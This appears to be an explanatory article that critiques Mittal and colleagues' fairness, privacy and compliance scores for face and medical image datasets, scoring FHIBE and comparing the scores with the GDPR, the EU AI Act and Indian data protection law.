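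Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a result, usually by adding random noise while a model is learning. This makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether a particular person was in the training data. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which the technique reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. A likely reason is that a small group provides few examples, and noise that hides individuals can also hide what those few have in common. Developers need group labels to notice the problem, which again puts fairness in conflict with privacy. Noise added during training also doesn't protect people whose photographs are in a public dataset, since anyone who downloads it can still see their faces.

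A developer can train a face recognition model on computer-generated pictures of people who do not exist, in any mix of groups. *SynthFaces* (2026) compares a model trained on a balanced synthetic dataset with one trained on faces from an earlier generator, Vec2Face. It measures how often each model fails to recognise two pictures of the same person, and divides the highest rate for any racial group by the lowest. Averaged over five standard tests, this ratio was 1.10 for the balanced dataset and 1.53 for Vec2Face. The paper calls this a 40% reduction, but the drop from 1.53 to 1.10 is 28%. The model trained on the balanced dataset was less accurate overall, and balance may not explain the whole improvement in fairness, since the two datasets came from different generators.

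Making synthetic faces still requires real ones. Mittal and colleagues note that face generators learn from large collections of real photographs, and that some reproduce pictures they were trained on. If a generator's makers never asked the people in those photographs for consent, a synthetic dataset made with it still depends on using their photographs without permission.

### Scoring FHIBE

FHIBE came out after the audit, but its documentation is detailed enough to score it roughly. It is also a fairer test of the formula than an Indian training set would be, because it is designed for comparing how well models work for different groups, which requires enough images of each group, whatever their shares of the population.

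On compliance FHIBE would get all three points, for approval by a review board, written consent and a right to withdraw at any time. Its fairness score depends on five items:

| Item | What FHIBE records | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | pronouns, with she/her and he/him roughly equal | about 0.65 |
| Skin tone | all six types, with fewer people of the lighter ones | up to 1 |
| Ethnicity | ancestry from 20 parts of the world | up to 1 |
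| Age | 18 to 75, or seven of the audit's ten bands | up to 0.70 |
| Source of labels | the participants themselves | 1 |

This assumes that an auditor would accept pronouns in place of sex and ancestry in place of ethnicity. The fairness score could reach 4.35, but Sony AI's *Data Card* says young people and people of African and Asian ancestry are over-represented. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, which gives a diversity of 0.72 across five world regions. If ancestry and age had the same diversity, the fairness score would be about 3.9, well above the audit's highest score of 2.71.

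The missing points for age result partly from an ethical decision. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that the project excluded minors because it is difficult to ensure their informed consent. The audit's formula deducts up to 0.3 points for excluding them.

FHIBE would lose three of the six privacy points because it records sensitive attributes such as ancestry, details of appearance such as facial hair, and the city and country where each picture was taken. It would keep the points for names, for revealing objects such as credit cards, which the team painted over, and for medical conditions, which the team published only as totals. Its score of 3 would be half that of Caltech 10K Web Faces, even though FHIBE's participants agreed to the release of this information and can have it deleted. The labels still carry some risk. Hutiri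 and Hoag warn that in some places a person's pronouns could expose them to discrimination.

These scores give an overall average of about 0.76, slightly above the 0.715 for Casual Conversations in the audit. If Sony AI deleted every label that lowers the privacy score or raises the fairness score, the average would fall only to 0.67, but the dataset would lose most of its value for finding bias.

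Like Casual Conversations, FHIBE is meant for testing. Its terms forbid training models on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. A training set made to the same standard would be very expensive. Sony AI spent about $308,500 collecting images, or $30 per published image, and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. At that rate, collecting as many images as BUPT-Balancedface contains would cost about $39 million.

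## The compliance score compared with the law, and the authors' advice to dataset makers

FHIBE would earn all three compliance points, as Casual Conversations does in the audit. But the score covers only a small part of data protection law, so full marks can't establish Mittal and colleagues' claim that Casual Conversations "satisfies all regulatory compliances".

### From fifteen legal points to three questions

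The authors start from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and list 15 of its rights and duties that could apply to datasets or machine learning. For instance, people can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and can complain to a regulator or go to court. Organisations must keep data secure, report breaches and protect children's data.

The compliance score uses three of the 15 items on the list. Consent earns one point, and deletion and correction share another. The third point, for institutional approval, comes from research practice rather than the list. Mittal and colleagues don't explain why they left out the other 12 items. The reason may be practical, since a dataset's paper or web page is more likely to mention consent than to show how securely a university stores its files.

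The score omits some important legal requirements. Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it in ways that conflict with that purpose, though later research generally counts as compatible if there are safeguards. If students let a university photograph them for a study of ageing, and a company then trained a surveillance product on the pictures, the dataset would still keep its point for consent.

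The compliance score also has no question about security, so a dataset that anyone can download scores the same as one that researchers can use only after signing an agreement. It doesn't cover who consented on behalf of children, although including children raises a dataset's fairness score. Carrying out an impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people, doesn't affect the compliance score either, although the GDPR requires one before a project that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data.

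### How the three questions differ from the GDPR

The paper cites Article 12 of the GDPR for consent, but that article covers how organisations must communicate with people and how quickly they must answer requests, normally within a month. The main rules on consent are in Articles 6, 7 and 9.

Article 6 lists six grounds for using personal data, including consent. A public university might instead rely on a task in the public interest, and a company on its "legitimate interests". The company would have to show that it needs the data and that people's interests and rights do not outweigh its reasons. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), that assessment also takes into account what happens once a model is in use. The maker of a public dataset can hardly know this in advance.

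Article 9 is stricter. It bans the use of data about ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, and of biometric data used to identify someone, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that people have clearly made public themselves, and research that EU or national law permits with safeguards. A photograph becomes biometric data only when a program processes it in a way that can identify the person. Sex and age are not on the Article 9 list, although the audit's privacy score treats gender as sensitive.

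A zero for consent therefore doesn't mean that a dataset is illegal. Mittal and colleagues concede this for de-identified health data, because HIPAA, the US health privacy law, doesn't restrict sharing it. CheXpert, Stanford's X-ray dataset, scored zero for compliance, but that isn't evidence that Stanford broke the law by releasing it.

A dataset can also get a yes for consent without meeting the GDPR's standard. The regulation requires consent to be informed, specific and freely given, and Article 7 lets people withdraw it at any time. A student whose professor asks for a photograph may not feel free to refuse. The auditors checked only whether a dataset's makers mentioned consent, which was all they could check from published documents.

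The GDPR doesn't require approval by an ethics board, though approval is still worth having because outsiders examine the project before it begins. But in the United States, federal rules exempt much research on publicly available information from full review. So the makers of a web dataset could have asked their university, learned that they needed no approval, and still have scored zero.

The right to have data deleted, in Article 17, is also limited to certain situations, such as when someone withdraws consent or an organisation has used the data unlawfully. Even then, researchers can refuse if deletion would make their work impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one face from a million would seldom do that, so this exception probably gives the makers of large face datasets little protection.

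A removal procedure is also of little use to people who don't know they are in a dataset. UTKFace offers one, but its pictures come from the web, and someone would first have to discover their own face among more than 20,000. Deleting a picture from one dataset can also leave copies in others. Balanced Faces in the Wild took its pictures from VGGFace2, so a picture deleted from VGGFace2 would remain in Balanced Faces in the Wild unless someone passed on the request.

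For de-identified X-rays, removing scans on request can conflict with privacy. A hospital can delete one patient's scan only if it keeps a record linking scans to patients. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation need not keep identifying information merely to answer such requests. A hospital that destroys the record protects its patients better, but loses the compliance point if it can no longer remove their scans.

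The compliance score measures whether a dataset's makers documented some good practices. A dataset that scores 3 could still break the law because of a vague consent form or an insecure server, and a lawful dataset could score 0.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

Since Mittal and colleagues first posted their preprint, the EU has adopted the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems and models. It affects datasets mainly through the companies that use them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The GDPR still applies in both cases.

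Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which means automatically collecting as many faces as possible from the internet or security cameras. Many of the audited datasets consist of faces from the web, but the ban probably reaches few of them. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude several kinds of collection:

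- scraping that looks only for particular people or a group chosen in advance, as the makers of a celebrity dataset might do;
- scraping without the help of AI;
- databases that existed before the ban, as long as nobody expands them by AI scraping;
- face databases for training or testing models, if they do not identify the people.

The last exclusion is awkward for datasets that include names. The guidelines also say that the ban covers any database that *can* be used for face recognition, even if it has other purposes, so the line between a training set and a recognition database is unclear. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could draw that line elsewhere.

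The GDPR may be the greater obstacle to scraping. According to the Commission's guidelines, untargeted scraping to build a face recognition database has no legal basis under the GDPR. Regulators in Italy, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI a total of €70 million between 2022 and 2024, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a report by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Clearview sells a service that searches for a person's face among pictures scraped from the web. The regulators found that it had no lawful ground for using the pictures and had failed to respect people's rights to see and delete their data. A university that shares pictures for research is in a different position, so the fines do not settle whether the audited datasets are lawful.

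Article 10 of the AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop high-risk systems. These include face recognition that identifies people at a distance and diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and error-free as possible for the system's intended purpose. Developers must check for biases and consider the places and people the system is meant for.

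This differs from the audit's idea of fairness. A Spanish hospital's X-ray software needs data that resemble the hospital's patients, perhaps with extra examples from small groups. A dataset with as many toddlers as 65-year-olds would get a higher fairness score but could be worse for that purpose. A dataset also can't satisfy Article 10 by itself, because the same pictures may suit one product and not another.

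The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to meet these standards. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as remote face identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Sensitive labels for finding bias

The same amendment changed a rule relevant to the fairness-privacy paradox. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity labels, to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its preamble gives the example of a tool that assesses applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from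 getting a permit. The permission already applies, so companies can use such data to look for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

An organisation may use the sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must record why it needed the sensitive data, limit and record access to them, and not share them with other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for strict limits in January 2026.

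A company could therefore label the ethnicity of people in its own test pictures, measure its error rates and delete the labels. It could not use Article 4a to justify publishing the labels, because other parties must not have access to them. The makers of a public dataset with ethnicity labels need another exception, such as the participants' explicit consent. Labels that come with a dataset raise its fairness score in the audit, but a company's private bias tests do not.

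The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. One would confirm legitimate interests as a possible ground for developing AI, and another would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets, according to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* adds that people would have an unconditional right to object. If these changes became law, a missing record of consent would be an even weaker sign of illegality in the EU.

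### Indian law

Mittal and colleagues also list privacy laws from other countries. For India they include the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019, which the government withdrew in 2022. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, two months before the preprint appeared, but the August 2024 revision still lists the 2019 bill.

The Indian Act relies mainly on consent but permits some uses without it. It gives people a right to have their data corrected or erased, and it requires a parent's consent for anyone under 18. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so a selfie that someone posted openly could fall outside the Act, though a picture of them that a friend posted might not. The Act also exempts research that follows government standards and doesn't lead to decisions about particular people, which could cover much academic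 work on faces.

The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025. Provisions on a new Data Protection Board took effect immediately, and the rules gave organisations until May 2027 to prepare for most of their duties.

India has since published guidance specifically on AI. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported that on 31 October 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training. The handbook is part of a scheme called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture.

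### What the authors advise

Mittal and colleagues advise dataset makers to get ethics approval and consent, to let people have their data removed or corrected, and to collect data from a diverse population. They also recommend publishing how many people from each group a dataset contains, in a way that protects privacy, and supplying a datasheet that covers the dataset's purpose, funding, licence and limitations. They point out that stating the intended use can help to restrict other uses under the GDPR, although their compliance score leaves out purpose.

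They also extend the datasheet of Gebru and colleagues. Some of the added questions ask for the fairness score and its parts. Others cover matters that the scores miss:

- whether sensitive characteristics are correlated with each other or with anything else in the data;
- which groups the people who collected and labelled the data belong to;
- who is responsible if someone's rights are violated;
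- what happens to a trained model when someone has their data removed.

The question about correlations would reveal a serious flaw in the fairness score. A dataset made up half of light-skinned women and half of dark-skinned men would get the same fairness score as one with equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and skin tone, because the formula treats the two attributes separately. But the first dataset would contain no dark-skinned women, the group for which Buolamwini and Gebru found the highest error rates.

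Another added question is whether the dataset follows the privacy laws of the maker's region. Gebru and colleagues deliberately asked for the relevant facts instead. Their approach seems better, because few researchers can judge whether a legal ground such as legitimate interests applies, but most can describe where they got their pictures and what they told the people in them.

Following the advice can be costly. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had made well-known datasets. Some complained that the field had no real guidelines. One team had filmed people assembling IKEA furniture, mostly students from the team's computer science department, and only a quarter of the participants were women. An existing program for tracking body positions worked less well on the women, but the team couldn't afford to recruit more. Orr and Crawford also warn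 that collecting more data about a marginalised group does not prevent harm if the finished system will be used to monitor that group.

Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that their standards are hard to meet and call them a "north star".

### Removing someone from a trained model

The hardest new question is about trained models. Training adjusts a model's many internal numbers a little at a time in response to many pictures. No single number holds one person's photograph, so a developer can't just find the relevant part and delete it.

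The surest method is to retrain the model without that person's pictures, which is expensive for a large model and impractical if requests arrive every week. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a removal affects only one of them. The combined system may be less accurate, because each model is trained on fewer examples. Other "unlearning" techniques are meant to make the finished model behave as if it had been trained without the pictures. Their success is difficult to prove, and Mittal and colleagues describe such techniques as "far from being perfect".

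Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. The commission had accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and about deleting the photographs of people who closed their accounts.

Everalbum had trained the models itself, but the maker of a public dataset often can't know who has downloaded it or what they have trained on it. The maker can use a datasheet to say what will happen to its own models and to ask users to retrain theirs, but it has little power to make them.

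### Two other approaches

In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) also used a rubric to evaluate datasets. They took their criteria from archives and libraries, where curators decide what to keep, record their reasons, and look after the material for future users. They applied the rubric to 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and examined how the datasets' makers had documented their decisions.

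The rubric proved hard to use because some terms had different meanings in the two fields, assessors could interpret the criteria differently, and applying them took expertise in curation. Mittal and colleagues' compliance score avoids much of this trouble by using yes/no questions, but these also need interpretation. For example, an auditor has to decide whether an ethics certificate for a survey counts as approval of the dataset. The authors report no test of whether two auditors would give the same scores.

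STANDING Together, an international project on health data, produced written recommendations instead of scores. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Experts and members of the public voted on 32 proposals over several rounds and agreed on 29. One set of recommendations covers how dataset makers should document what their data contain and lack, and the other covers how people who use the data can find and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities.

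Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt investigation, not to serve as a checklist. They regard missing information as a limitation, much as the audit counts it as a no, but they also argue that every dataset has limitations and that openness about them is valuable. Under the audit's rules, a hospital gets no credit for warning users that its X-rays include few women, even though that warning could be more useful than the dataset's score to someone building a diagnostic tool.
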